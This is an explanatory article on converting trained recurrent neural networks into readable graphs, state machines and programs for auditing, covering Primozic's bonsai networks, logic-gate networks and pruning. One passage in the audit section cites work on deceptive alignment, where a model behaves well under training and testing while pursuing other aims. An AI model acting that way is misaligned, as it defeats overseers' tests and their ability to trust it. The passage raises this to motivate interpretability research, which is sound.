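# Converting Trained Recurrent Networks into Readable Computation Graphs

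## Recurrent networks, computation graphs and audits

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence step by step and feeds its memory back in at each step. RNNs became a standard tool for handwriting recognition and machine translation in the 2010s, but transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, have since replaced them for much of that work. Training an RNN produces tables of numbers that a computer can use to calculate the right answers, but a person who reads them learns almost nothing about how the network gets those answers. Researchers and hobbyists have therefore tried to convert trained RNNs into computation graphs, which are diagrams of a calculation in which nodes are operations and edges carry values between them. If the graph is small enough, a person can follow it from input to output and check what the network does. The graph must also describe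 the same network, which is hard to guarantee.

### One neuron, two steps

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through an activation function. Training adjusts the weights and biases in many small steps until the outputs match a set of examples. The activation function makes the calculation nonlinear; without one, any stack of neurons would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Two common choices are ReLU, which turns negative totals into 0 and leaves other totals unchanged, and tanh, which maps any total to a value between −1 and 1 (tanh of 0.5 is about 0.46, tanh of 3 about 0.995).

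Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, describe an RNN with two equations:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

yₜ = g(hₜ)

Here xₜ is the input at step t and yₜ is the output. The hidden state hₜ is the list of numbers that the network carries from one time step to the next. The functions f and g contain all the weights, and they stay the same at every step.

Take the smallest case, a hidden state with one number in it. Let the neuron's recurrent weight (the weight on its own previous value) be 0.5, its input weight 1 and its bias −0.2, and let the output be twice the hidden state. Then hₜ = ReLU(0.5hₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 0.2) and yₜ = 2hₜ. Start with h₀ = 0 and feed in a 1 followed by a 0:

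- Step 1: h₁ = ReLU(0 + 1 − 0.2) = 0.8, so y₁ = 1.6.
- Step 2: h₂ = ReLU(0.4 + 0 − 0.2) = 0.2, so y₂ = 0.4.

If both inputs are 0 instead, both totals are −0.2, ReLU turns them into 0, and the second output is 0. The input at step 2 is the same in both runs, but the outputs differ because h₁ depends on the first input.

The tables grow quickly as neurons are added, since every neuron can feed every neuron at the next step. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in January 2026, includes a 16-neuron network that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. The network has 16 input weights, 256 recurrent weights and 160 output weights, 432 in all.

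### Unrolled and folded drawings

In the *Sequence Modeling* chapter of their textbook *Deep Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville define a computational graph as "a way to formalize the structure of a set of computations". There are two ways to draw the graph of an RNN.

The unrolled drawing has one copy of the network per time step. For the two-step run above, it shows two copies of the neuron side by side, with an edge carrying the value 0.8 from the first to the second. Time runs from left to right and no edge loops back, so the order of the calculation is obvious.

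The folded drawing shows the neuron only once. Its outgoing edge loops back to it through a state node, which stores a value until the next time step and performs no calculation. The state node supplies its old value throughout a step and takes the new value only when the step ends, so the loop never occurs within one calculation. The textbook chapter *Recurrent Neural Networks*, from *Dive into Deep Learning*, likewise explains that recurrent edges pass information between adjacent time steps, which makes the order of calculation unambiguous. In *Building RNN Architecture Visualizations With TikZ*, Casey Primozic, a programmer who turns small RNNs into graphs, uses a dashed line to distinguish connections between time steps from those within a step.

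People who want to understand a network try to read the folded drawing because it stays the same size and covers sequences of every length. The unrolled drawing of a 1,000-symbol run contains 1,000 copies of the same weights, and a run of 1,001 symbols needs another drawing. The state nodes in the folded drawing also show everything the network can carry forward, which is usually what one wants to know about a system with memory. However, the reader has to step through time mentally or run an animation, and the unrolled drawing is often easier to use for tracing one particular input.

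### Three forms a conversion can aim at

Consider a network whose only task is to output, at each step, the bit it read one step earlier. At the first step, when there is no earlier bit, it outputs 0. An input of 1, 1, 0 should give 0, 1, 1.

A *graph of neurons* for this task needs two neurons, A and B, and one state node, S:

```
input ──> [A] - - -> (S) ──> [B] ──> output
```

Both neurons have a weight of 1, a bias of 0 and a ReLU, which leaves a 0 or a 1 unchanged. S starts at 0. On each step, B passes on the bit in S, A passes on the new bit, and the new bit then replaces the old one in S. Each square node corresponds to a neuron in the network, so a reader who finds something odd in the drawing knows which weights to check.

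A *state diagram* describes the same behaviour without any neurons. It is a drawing of a finite-state machine, a device with a fixed list of states and a table saying which state follows each input. A node in a state diagram is a whole state of the network, and an edge is a move from one state to another. The previous-bit machine has two states and starts in "last bit was 0":

| Current state | On reading 0 | On reading 1 |
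|---|---|---|
| Last bit was 0 | Output 0, stay | Output 0, go to "last bit was 1" |
| Last bit was 1 | Output 1, go to "last bit was 0" | Output 1, stay |

This version attaches the outputs to the moves. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) use such machines, called transducers, in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*. Much of the older literature instead uses deterministic finite automata (DFAs), which only accept or reject a string. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, define a DFA by its alphabet, states, start state, accepting states and transition table. The choice affects the size of the diagram. A DFA that accepts exactly when the previous-bit output is 1 must track the last two bits, so it needs four states where the transducer needs two.

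Whether a graph of neurons or a state diagram is easier to read depends on the task. If the network must output the bit from ten steps ago, the graph of neurons is a chain of ten state nodes, which is easy to read, while the state diagram needs 1,024 states, one for each combination of ten stored bits. But if a network has many heavily interconnected neurons and only ever reaches three distinct states, the state diagram is much easier to read.

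A *program* is the third form:

```
last = 0
for bit in bits:
    print(last)
    last = bit
```

Michaud and colleagues generate Python programs of roughly this kind from trained RNNs. They contrast fuzzy, continuous networks with precise, discrete programs, and count precision and ease of verification among the advantages of programs. A program can also use a variable that counts or adds, so it doesn't have to list every state. But neither the program nor the state diagram has a part that represents neuron A, so neither shows how the network itself divides up the work.

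### Where the idea comes from

The state diagram came first. In 1989 Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland found that the hidden states of a trained RNN form clusters, which can represent the states of the automaton that generated the training data. Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992) then extracted complete automata in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*. Researchers still use the approach. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) apply a newer variant in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* to see how training changes a network's internal states, and Ginn and colleagues credit the 1990s work as their inspiration. Readable graphs of neurons have a more informal history. Primozic's blog post "Growing Bonsai Networks with RNNs" (23 July 2023) describes "bonsai networks", very sparse graphs made by training and then pruning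 RNNs.

### What an audit asks

Auditing a network means checking, from its structure as well as its outputs, what it does and whether it has a stated property. Testing uses only the outputs. This can be enough for short inputs, since a computer can try all 65,535 strings of at most 15 bits, including the empty string. At exactly 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ strings, which is too many to test exhaustively.

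A network's error rate on tested inputs may not hold for untested inputs that differ from them. Omlin and Giles trained 25 networks on 1,000 example strings from a randomly generated 10-state automaton. The networks averaged an error rate of 0.84% on all strings of up to 15 bits and 4.61% on random strings of 100 bits. An exhaustive test of the short strings would therefore have understated the error rate on the longer ones by a factor of more than five.

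Tests can miss rare failures even when the inputs are of the right kind. The smallest network that ARC analyses in detail has 10 weights and compares two numbers, and it errs about once in 13,000 inputs. It would get a perfect score on a test of 1,000 random inputs roughly 93% of the time. ARC instead worked out the error rate from the weights, using an argument that "reasons deductively based on the structure of the model", and the result was very close to the measured rate.

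Some people need that sort of answer before they can use a model. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) say that credit scoring and medical diagnosis may require a model to be validated before use. Advanced AI also raises a concern about deception. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that behavioural safety measures, such as deliberate attempts to provoke bad outputs, are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under training and testing while it pursues other aims. Deception is not a concern in a small network that delays a bit, but such networks let people test whether inspecting a model's internals works in cases where they already know the answer.

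Having a network's weights does not help much in practice with auditing it without a graph, even though the weights in a sense already contain its structure. Here are two networks for the previous-bit task, each with two neurons, no biases and, to keep the arithmetic simple, no activation function. All hidden values start at 0.

| | Sparse network | Dense network |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | aₜ = xₜ | pₜ = 2pₜ₋₁ − qₜ₋₁ + xₜ |
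| Second neuron | bₜ = aₜ₋₁ | qₜ = 4pₜ₋₁ − 2qₜ₋₁ + xₜ |
| Output | yₜ = bₜ | yₜ = qₜ − pₜ |

The sparse and dense networks give identical outputs for every input. For the input 1, 0, 0, the dense network's hidden state goes through (1, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 0), and the network correctly outputs 0, 1, 0. The networks differ in sparsity, the share of weights that are zero and so need no edge in the graph. Each network has eight weights. Five are zero in the sparse network, a sparsity of 62.5%, and none are zero in the dense one.

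An auditor might ask whether a bit from two or more steps back can ever affect the output. In the sparse network, the connections show that it can't, because b receives only a, and a receives only the current input. It can't in the dense network either, because the contributions of old bits cancel exactly after one step. This is hard to see from the connections, since each neuron feeds both itself and the other one, but multiplying the 2-by-2 table of recurrent weights by itself proves it by giving four zeros. A reader has to know to do that calculation, and once there are ReLUs between the steps, it is no longer enough to answer the question.

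Training also usually produces dense tables. Michaud and colleagues searched for the smallest network that could solve each of their tasks, and even then the weights typically looked random. Their explanation is that many different weight tables produce identical behaviour, as the two above do, and the random starting point of training determines which one results. ARC has all 432 weights of its 16-neuron network and has put substantial effort into studying them, but still does not fully understand the network.

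A readable graph avoids this problem only if it matches the network. Fidelity is how closely the simplified graph reproduces the trained network's outputs, including its mistakes. Papers differ in how much fidelity they require. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) aims for an automaton that classifies sequences in a way "observably equivalent" to the network, while the review *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* accepts models that "mimic the network to a satisfactory degree".

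An extracted automaton can be accurate on the task without being faithful to the network. In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues trained networks on strings from a 10-state automaton that they had not looked at. The trained networks misclassified a small fraction, usually under 1%, of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 bits. The automaton that the team extracted from them classified strings of every length correctly. This is the best possible result for somebody who wants to discover the unknown rule, but an auditor who examined only the extracted automaton would miss the network's errors and wrongly pass it.

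## Making every node perform the same operation

A graph of neurons is easiest to read when all its nodes perform the same kind of operation and differ only in their connections and constants. The reader, and any software that runs or simplifies the graph, then needs only one rule. Trained RNNs don't always have this form. It may require rewriting the network's calculation after training or choosing a suitable form beforehand. Primozic chose the form of the bonsai networks before training them.

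### Separating the output from the memory

A cell is the part of an RNN that performs one time step. Primozic started from the plain cell in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library:

hₜ = A(W·xₜ + U·hₜ₋₁ + b)

W and U are the weight tables for the input and the old state, b holds the biases, and A is the activation function. hₜ is both the new state and the cell's output.

A literal drawing of this equation multiplies the input by W, multiplies the old state by U, and joins the two products with a bare addition before the activation. The addition is a different kind of node because it has no weights or activation. This difference comes from the notation. If the input and the old state are written as a single list, and W and U are placed side by side as a single table, the two products and the addition become one weighted sum. Every unit of the plain cell then performs the same operation. It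 sums its weighted inputs, adds a bias and applies the activation.

The shared output and state matter more, because everything the cell outputs also enters its memory. In *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks*, Primozic describes a small RNN that outputs 1 when the current bit and the previous bit are both 1. One neuron stores the current bit by computing the next state as 1 times the input plus 0 times the old state. Another neuron multiplies the current bit and the stored bit by 1/3 each and adds them, which gives 0, 1/3 or 2/3, and rounding at 0.5 gives 1 only when both bits are 1. The plain cell would also need two units, but both would belong to the state. The second unit's answer would feed back into both units at the next step, although it isn't needed there, and training would have to push those weights to zero.

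Primozic's altered cell makes the split permanent. It has separate output neurons (o) and recurrent neurons (s), and both kinds read the current input together with the stored values:

oₜ = A(Wₒ·[xₜ, sₜ₋₁] + bₒ)

sₜ = A(Wᵣ·[xₜ, sₜ₋₁] + bᵣ)

The drawing code in *Building RNN Architecture Visualizations With TikZ* has the same layout, with a separate weight table, bias, addition and activation on the recurrent path. Each state node has at most one incoming edge, from its own recurrent neuron.

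Suppose a cell has k inputs, n recurrent neurons and m output neurons. The altered cell has (k + n)(n + m) weights. A plain cell with the same number of neurons has (k + n + m)(n + m), because its output neurons also feed back. One network that Primozic trained to repeat the previous input has one input, one recurrent neuron and four output neurons. Its cell has 10 weights and one state node, while the plain version would have 30 weights and five state nodes. Pruning could later remove many of the extra edges, but only if training left them unused.

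People often put a separate output layer after a plain cell, which lets the output depend on part of the state instead of all of it. That layer receives only the new state, so the cell has to store any information from the current input there before the layer can use it.

### An activation function that computes logic gates

The activation function determines which functions a node can compute. An ordinary neuron that thresholds its total input draws a single straight boundary between inputs that give true and inputs that give false. It can therefore compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two binary inputs, but not XOR, which is true when the inputs differ, or XNOR, which is true when they match. After some trial and error, Primozic designed an activation function called Ameo to let one neuron compute any of the 16 exactly.

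Ameo represents false as −1 and true as +1. Its output stays at −1 for very low totals, rises to +1, falls through zero to −1, then rises again and stays at +1. It therefore crosses zero three times, while tanh crosses once. Primozic compares the shape to a single period of a flattened sine wave in *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition*.

The extra crossings allow a single neuron to compute "a ? b : c", a conditional that returns b if a is true and c otherwise. Primozic's solution gives a, b and c the weights −1, 3 and 2, with a bias of −1:

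| a | b | c | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −7 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | 5 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −5 | −1 |

A total of −1 gives +1 while a total of 1 gives −1, which no steadily rising function can do. The same values yield four familiar gates from a neuron with two inputs, both with weight 1. Only the bias changes:

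| Bias | Both inputs −1 | One of each | Both inputs +1 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | AND |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | XOR |
| 1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | XNOR |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | +1 | OR |

A person reading such a graph therefore has to look at the constants as well as the edges. A neuron with a single input, a weight of 1 and no bias inverts the signal, because Ameo maps 1 to −1. This neuron is easy to mistake for one that copies its input, which needs a weight of −1.

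There are 256 possible functions of three inputs, and a plain threshold neuron can compute 104 of them. Primozic found exact Ameo solutions for 224 of the 256 by brute-force search, and for the other 32 found weights that give the right sign but not exactly −1 or +1. Other wavy functions, such as x·cos(x), can also solve XOR in one neuron, but x·cos(x) is unbounded and reaches the target values only at isolated points.

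Training is harder with a function that changes direction. The gradient, which determines the direction in which training moves each weight, can point towards a nearby solution that is worse than one further away, and it is zero where the function is flat. Primozic later made versions with curved segments, which keep more totals close to −1 or +1, and slightly sloping ends. The weights for the logic gates stay the same, so the tables above also hold for these versions, apart from a very small error from the sloping ends.

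### Learning the starting values

RNN libraries usually set the hidden state to zero before the first step. With Ameo and ±1 signals, zero is neither true nor false, so the network needs a way to handle a value that never occurs again.

One example is the network that repeats the previous input and outputs −1 at the first step. If its state starts at −1, the output neuron only has to copy the stored value, which takes a weight of −1 and no bias. If the state starts at 0, that neuron outputs 0 instead of −1. A weight of 2 and a bias of −3 would fix this, since the totals for stored values of −1, 0 and +1 are then −5, −3 and −1, which Ameo maps to −1, −1 and +1. The fix adds one constant here, but it can take much more when the network has to start a pattern with no input. Ameo maps zero to zero, so without biases or input, a network that started at zero would output zero forever.

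Primozic made the initial states trainable, so that gradient descent adjusts them, and reports that the resulting graphs were smaller and easier to understand. Each trainable initial state adds only a constant to an existing state node. The software package *Trainable Initial State RNN* adds the same option to standard TensorFlow cells, so the idea isn't specific to bonsai networks.

### Does a clever node count as cheating?

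Adam Pearce commented on the bonsai post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that the exotic activation function "almost feels like cheating". Pearce wanted the model to learn the useful structures and people to understand them afterwards. Another commenter doubted that hand-designing such a function made networks more interpretable. Moving complexity from the edges into the node makes the drawing tidier but doesn't necessarily simplify the calculation.

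The objection is right about node counts. XOR takes one node with Ameo, but with ReLU it takes three, one of which combines the other two. If a graph has a third as many nodes because each node does three times as much, nobody has learned anything new about the task. Node counts can be compared fairly only between graphs that use the same activation function.

I think the nodes are still readable, because a reader has to learn Ameo's shape only once and can replace any node that has two or three binary inputs with a truth table of four or eight rows.

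 The replacement stops working when a node has many inputs or carries values between −1 and +1.

Primozic ran into this when training a network to add two 8-bit numbers. The network had 422 parameters and three layers of 12, 10 and 8 neurons, with Ameo in the first layer and tanh in the others. Primozic expected it to build an adder out of logic gates. Instead, many of the first-layer weights doubled from each bit to the next and matched across the two numbers, so a neuron's weighted sum was a scaled version of the sum of the two numbers. Ameo then turned that sum into a wave that rose and fell at about the rate at which a particular binary digit of the answer changes. For some digits, one neuron did nearly all of the computation. Primozic could not get a network this small to learn addition with tanh alone. A truth table for a neuron with 16 binary inputs has 65,536 rows, and reading it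 would not reveal this method.

The choice of function also affects which solutions training finds. *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions* (2026) makes use of this effect by using AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, to search for activation functions that favour a chosen kind of solution. The effect is a limitation for an audit, because Ameo and the altered cell have to be in place before training. They help people train a readable network, but they don't help with a tanh network that has already been trained.

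### Cells that multiply signals

Many existing RNNs use gated cells, which control their memory by multiplication. The best known is the LSTM (long short-term memory). For each unit it computes

cₜ = fₜ·cₜ₋₁ + iₜ·gₜ

hₜ = oₜ·tanh(cₜ)

Here c is the stored value and g is a candidate for storage. The gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old value to keep, how much of the candidate to add and how much of the result to output. The gates and the candidate are all ordinary neurons. But each product is of two changing signals, whereas a uniform node multiplies signals only by fixed weights.

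The most faithful option is to add multiplication nodes. One LSTM unit then becomes four ordinary neurons, three multiplications, an addition and a tanh, plus two state nodes for c and h. The graph is exact, but each unit takes nine operations instead of one, and the graph has several kinds of node. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is simpler than the LSTM, also uses three multiplications in its usual form.

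Approximation works well if the gates are nearly always close to 0 or 1. For bits, multiplication is the same as AND. A GRU blends its old value h with a new candidate n as z·h + (1 − z)·n, and if z is always 0 or 1, this is "z ? h : n", the conditional that one Ameo neuron can compute. If a gate stays slightly off these values, the error from rounding it grows over time. For example, if a forget gate holds at 0.95, only about 60% of a stored value remains after ten steps, while a graph that rounds the gate to 1 keeps all of it.

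The third option is to train a simpler cell to imitate the gated one. This gives uniform nodes from the start, but it produces a second network, and someone then has to show that the new network makes the same mistakes as the original.

### Two-input logic gates as nodes

Another kind of uniform node is a two-input logic gate, which has no weights. Two bits have four possible combinations, and a gate can output 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible two-input gates. Two are constants, four copy or invert one input and ignore the other, and ten use both.

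Gradient descent can't directly train a choice among 16 discrete gates. In 2022, Felix Petersen and colleagues solved this for networks without memory by making both the signals and the choice of gate continuous. During training, signals can take any value from 0 to 1, so AND becomes x₁·x₂ and OR becomes x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂. Each node computes all 16 gates and takes a weighted average of their outputs. The weights come from a softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and training adjusts the scores. After training, each node keeps only its highest-weighted gate, a step called collapse.

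For example, suppose a node is 60% AND and 40% OR. With inputs 1 and 0, AND gives 0 and OR gives 1, so the node outputs 0.4 during training. After collapse it is a pure AND gate and outputs 0. The nodes that receive its output may depend on receiving 0.4.

Bührer, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, built the first recurrent version and trained it to translate English into German. It used sequences of up to 16 words and a shared vocabulary of 16,000. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100:

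| Model | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 5.98 |
| GRU | 5.41 |
| Logic gates before collapse | 5.00 |
| Plain RNN | 4.59 |
| Logic gates after collapse | 4.39 |

All of these scores are very low, so the experiment compares small models but provides little evidence about useful translation. The gate network performs better than the plain RNN before collapse but worse afterwards, and only the collapsed version can be drawn as a logic circuit.

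The gate network remembered earlier words much better than the plain RNN and the GRU. When asked to output the word from several positions earlier, it stayed above 97% accuracy for delays of up to four words, while the other two fell below 55%. At a delay of 12 words, accuracy was 64.6% for the gate network, 28.1% for the GRU and 2.1% for the RNN. This is probably because one of the 16 gates copies a bit, so a stored bit doesn't have to fade.

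The collapsed network has 1.526 million gates. It isn't entirely uniform, since a table of 16.384 million parameters first turns each word into 1,024 bits, and the final step scores each vocabulary word by adding up the outputs of 30 gates. The wiring is also less informative than in a bonsai network. Each gate's two inputs are chosen at random before training and stay fixed, so an edge isn't evidence that the connection is useful.

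### Why collapse goes wrong

The change in performance at collapse is called the discretization gap. The gap can remain even when every node puts almost all its weight on one gate. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, proves that even then, and even if the relaxed network is the best possible, choosing each node's highest-weighted gate can give a worse circuit than another choice of gates.

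Small uncertainties about each node's operation can add up across many nodes. Suppose each node in a chain of 100 is 99.3% "copy the input" and 0.7% "always output 0". If a 1 enters the chain, the relaxed network outputs 0.993¹⁰⁰, or about 0.5. After collapse, every node copies its input, so the output is 1. In an RNN, a single such node can cause the same discrepancy if a signal loops through it for 100 steps.

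Gerlach also tested real networks, but these were image classifiers without recurrence. A node's uncertainty poorly predicted how much fixing its gate would change the loss. An estimate based on the gradient of the task loss worked better, as long as it was applied only to the node's highest-weighted gate. When Gerlach used the estimate to choose among all gates, it often led to choices that made the network worse.

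### Three values instead of two

*On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate Networks* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) adds a third value, so each signal is −1 for false, 0 for unknown or +1 for true. Two inputs have nine possible combinations of values, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 possible gates, too many to average at every node. Each node instead computes a polynomial with nine trainable coefficients. These coefficients determine the nine entries of the gate's truth table and vice versa, so rounding the entries to −1, 0 or +1 always gives a valid gate.

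Rounding the nodes one at a time fails in a recurrent network, because each error feeds into later steps and changes the inputs to the other gates. The team therefore records the trained network's outputs on sample sequences and goes through the gates from output to input, replacing each with whichever candidate best preserves those outputs. It repeats this until no replacement helps, usually after three to seven passes.

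They tested the method on a simulated agent moving through a maze, where the network had to judge at each step whether the agent's whole path would satisfy a safety rule. The finished circuits averaged 69.8% accuracy over six rules when the training labels came from the original measurements, and 64.0% when the labels came from measurements rounded to three values. A plain RNN averaged 71.4%. Some circuits lost no accuracy in the conversion, but one fell from 77.9% to 55.4%.

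An auditor would value the circuits because, in most of their gates, replacing a known input with "unknown" can change the output to "unknown" but can never flip it between true and false. If every gate in a circuit has this property, the whole circuit is guaranteed to have it at each step, without testing. Only 76% to 86% of the gates in the finished circuits came from the set that ensures this property, so the guarantee did not fully cover them. Even so, hiding one input left 96.7% of verdicts unflipped in the circuits trained on rounded labels, compared with 91.3% for the RNN.

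An earlier LessWrong post proposed a more ambitious route to three-valued networks. The plan was to train a large RNN as a language model, round its weights to −1, 0 or +1, delete the zeros, and replace the additions and activations with digital circuits. Standard tools could then simplify the logic, and SAT solvers, which search for inputs that make a logical formula true, could check its properties. The hope was that the simplified circuit would separate into mostly independent modules, but the post described this as a suspicion without a solid argument behind it.

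Commenters were doubtful. One argued that a competitive network with such coarse weights would need many more neurons and would be no easier to interpret. Another guessed it might need 10,000 times as many weights, but thought a huge network could still be readable if each part did fewer things. A third pointed out that gradient descent doesn't work well on discrete weights, and that rounding a trained network's weights tends to make it much less accurate. The author agreed that success was unlikely but planned to try anyway.

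The translation experiment gives some evidence on the size question. Excluding the word tables, Bührer and colleagues' collapsed network has 1.53 million gates and their plain RNN has 4.4 million parameters, which is nowhere near a 10,000-fold increase. However, they trained the gates directly instead of converting an existing RNN, and the collapsed network translated slightly worse than the plain RNN.

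### Uniform graphs can still be huge

A graph made of simpler nodes usually needs more of them. The conditional "a ? b : c" takes one Ameo neuron or three two-input gates. A neuron that adds up 15 bits with equal weights is a single node in a graph of neurons. Gates can do the same addition with full adders, which take three bits and output the number of ones as a two-bit number. Each full adder replaces three bits with two, so reducing 15 bits to a four-bit total takes 11 of them. At five gates each, that is 55 gates, not counting any that compare the total with a threshold.

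Each of those gates is trivial to understand, but the translation network has 1.526 million of them. A person who looked at one gate per second for eight hours a day would need 53 days to see them all, and would still not know how they work together.

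## Turning weights into edges and deleting what does nothing

Primozic's conversion first draws every weight in the trained network as an edge, including weights very close to zero. To keep the graph small, it then deletes as much as it can without making the answers wrong.

### The conversion step by step

1. Draw a node for each neuron and an edge for each weight. Give each recurrent neuron a state node, with a dashed edge leading to it.
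2. Pick a threshold and delete every edge whose weight is closer to zero than that, which is called clipping. Run the clipped graph on random inputs for tens of thousands of steps and compare its outputs with the right answers. Keep the highest threshold at which the graph still gets them right.
3. Search in the same way for the highest threshold below which biases can become zero.
4. Search for the coarsest rounding of the weights, biases and initial states that passes the same test.
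5. Starting from the outputs, follow the edges backwards and mark every neuron on the way. Delete the unmarked neurons and their edges.

Because the nodes are uniform, software can run the graph directly and check its outputs after each change. The correct outputs come from a short Python function that Primozic wrote to generate the training data.

A network with 14 weights has at most 15 different clipped versions, so a computer can try them all. Larger networks need a faster method. *Connectivity Matters* (Vysogorets and Kempe, 2021) uses binary search, which halves the range of candidate thresholds with each try, to reach a chosen level of sparsity. This works because raising the threshold never brings an edge back. However, raising the threshold may break the graph by deleting one of two edges that had cancelled each other out, and raising it further may repair the graph by deleting the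 other. A binary search for the highest threshold that keeps the graph correct can therefore settle on one that is too low.

### A network that repeats the previous input

Primozic's network for repeating the previous input has one recurrent neuron, R, whose output goes to the state node S, and four output neurons, O1 to O4, which feed a final output. These are its weights:

| Neuron | On the input | On the value in S | To the final output |
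|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | −0.00009 | −0.00021 | −0.00003 |
| O2 | 0.00021 | 0.490 | 0.603 |
| O3 | 0.579 | −0.00048 | 0.00035 |
| O4 | −0.00002 | −0.898 | −0.872 |
| R | 1.570 | −0.00017 | none |

The 14 weights become 14 edges. The dashed edge from R to S is extra and has no weight, since it passes R's output on unchanged. Eight of the weights are below 0.0005 in size and the other six are above 0.49, so any threshold in the wide gap between them leaves the same graph:

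```
input ──> [R] - - -> (S) ──> [O2] ──> output
                      └────> [O4] ──> output
input ──> [O3]
```

The backward search from the output reaches O2, O4, S and R, but not O1, which has lost all its edges, or O3, whose edge to the output had a weight of only 0.00035. Deleting O3 also removes its edge from the input, which had a weight of 0.579, and leaves five edges in the graph.

Suppose R has no bias and the final output only adds its weighted inputs. An input of +1 then gives R a total of 1.57, and an input of −1 gives −1.57. Ameo crosses zero at −2, 0 and 2, and reverses the sign of any total between −2 and 2. S therefore holds a negative value after a +1 and a positive value after a −1.

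Take those stored values as exactly −1 and +1, and use the straight-line version of Ameo, which turns any total t between −1 and 1 into −t. O2 has a bias of 0.163 and O4 a bias of −0.096, so the next step goes like this:

| | Previous input +1 | Previous input −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Value in S | −1 | +1 |
| Total at O2 | −0.33 | 0.65 |
| Output of O2 | 0.33 | −0.65 |
| Total at O4 | 0.80 | −0.99 |
| Output of O4 | −0.80 | 0.99 |
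| Final output | 0.90 | −1.26 |

The final output has the same sign as the previous input, because the signal changes sign once on its way into S and again on its way out. Without the two biases, the outputs would be 1.08 and −1.08, so the bias search can remove both biases.

In this example, the rounding search stops at the nearest 0.5. Rounding to that step turns the five weights into 1.5, 0.5, −1, 0.5 and −1, and the signs are still correct. Rounding to the nearest whole number turns R's weight into 2, which makes R's total 2 or −2. Ameo maps both to zero, so S no longer retains the input. In the LessWrong comments on *growing bonsai networks with rnns*, Primozic wrote that many neurons develop whole-number weights on their own, but that forcing every weight in a network to be a whole number worked only in very simple cases.

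The remaining graph does the same as the earlier previous-bit program, with −1 as the starting value:

```
state = -1
for x in inputs:
    print(state)
    state = x
```

The first line corresponds to the initial value of S, the third to the path from S through O2 and O4, and the fourth to the path from the input through R. The only difference is that S stores the opposite of `state`, so S has to start positive to produce −1 at the first step.

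The graph can have fewer than five edges if the test checks only the signs of the outputs. O2 and O4 both read S, and O4 alone would give 0.70 and −0.87, which have the right signs. The threshold can then rise to about 0.8, which leaves a single chain of three edges. A test that also requires the outputs to stay close to their original values would need a lower threshold, which could keep more edges.

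### Why dead nodes go last

The backward search has to run after clipping and rounding. If it ran first, it would delete nothing here, because none of the 14 weights is exactly zero and every neuron has a route to the output. Clipping breaks some of those routes, and rounding can break more, for example by turning a weight of 0.2 into 0.

The order of the other searches matters too, because each one starts from the graph that the previous one left. Suppose an output is 0.5 away from changing sign, and clipping and rounding would each move it 0.3 closer. Either change would pass the test alone, but both together would flip the sign, so whichever search runs second is limited to a smaller change.

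Vysogorets and Kempe distinguish direct sparsity, the share of weights that pruning deletes, from effective sparsity, which also counts the surviving weights that can no longer affect the output. In their illustration, pruning removes 11 of 21 edges and leaves another five unable to affect the output, so only five still do. In Primozic's example, direct sparsity is 8 of 14, or 57%, and effective sparsity is 9 of 14, or 64%.

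The gap widens as pruning gets more severe. When Vysogorets and Kempe deleted 99% of the weights in a small image classifier at random, only about one weight in 1,000 still had any effect. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) reports similar dead ends in an image-recognition network, and notes that removing them doesn't change what the remaining circuit computes. Severe pruning can also cut every route from the input to the output, which happened to 6% of the circuits at a sparsity setting of 0.01 and 81% at 0.001. Such a graph would fail Primozic's test unless the task needed no input.

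Some tasks need no input, such as one where Primozic's network outputs −1, −1, 1 over and over. Vysogorets and Kempe count an edge as inactive if it lies on no path from input to output, so their rule would delete this whole network. The backward search keeps it because the search starts from the output and doesn't require a path to an input.

The backward search also keeps neurons that have connections but contribute nothing. *AP* (2022) distinguishes statically dead ReLU neurons, which have lost all their weights, from dynamically dead ones, which still have some weights but always output zero. Similarly, an Ameo neuron whose total never falls below 3 always outputs +1, so it could be replaced by adjusting the next node's bias. Finding such neurons requires running the graph and recording the values at each node.

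### Large weights that do nothing and small ones that matter

*Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) describes the usual form of magnitude pruning, which ranks the weights by absolute value and deletes the smallest until the network reaches a chosen sparsity. Primozic's clipping uses the same ranking but stops based on the test results, which prevents obvious damage but can't correct mistakes in the ranking.

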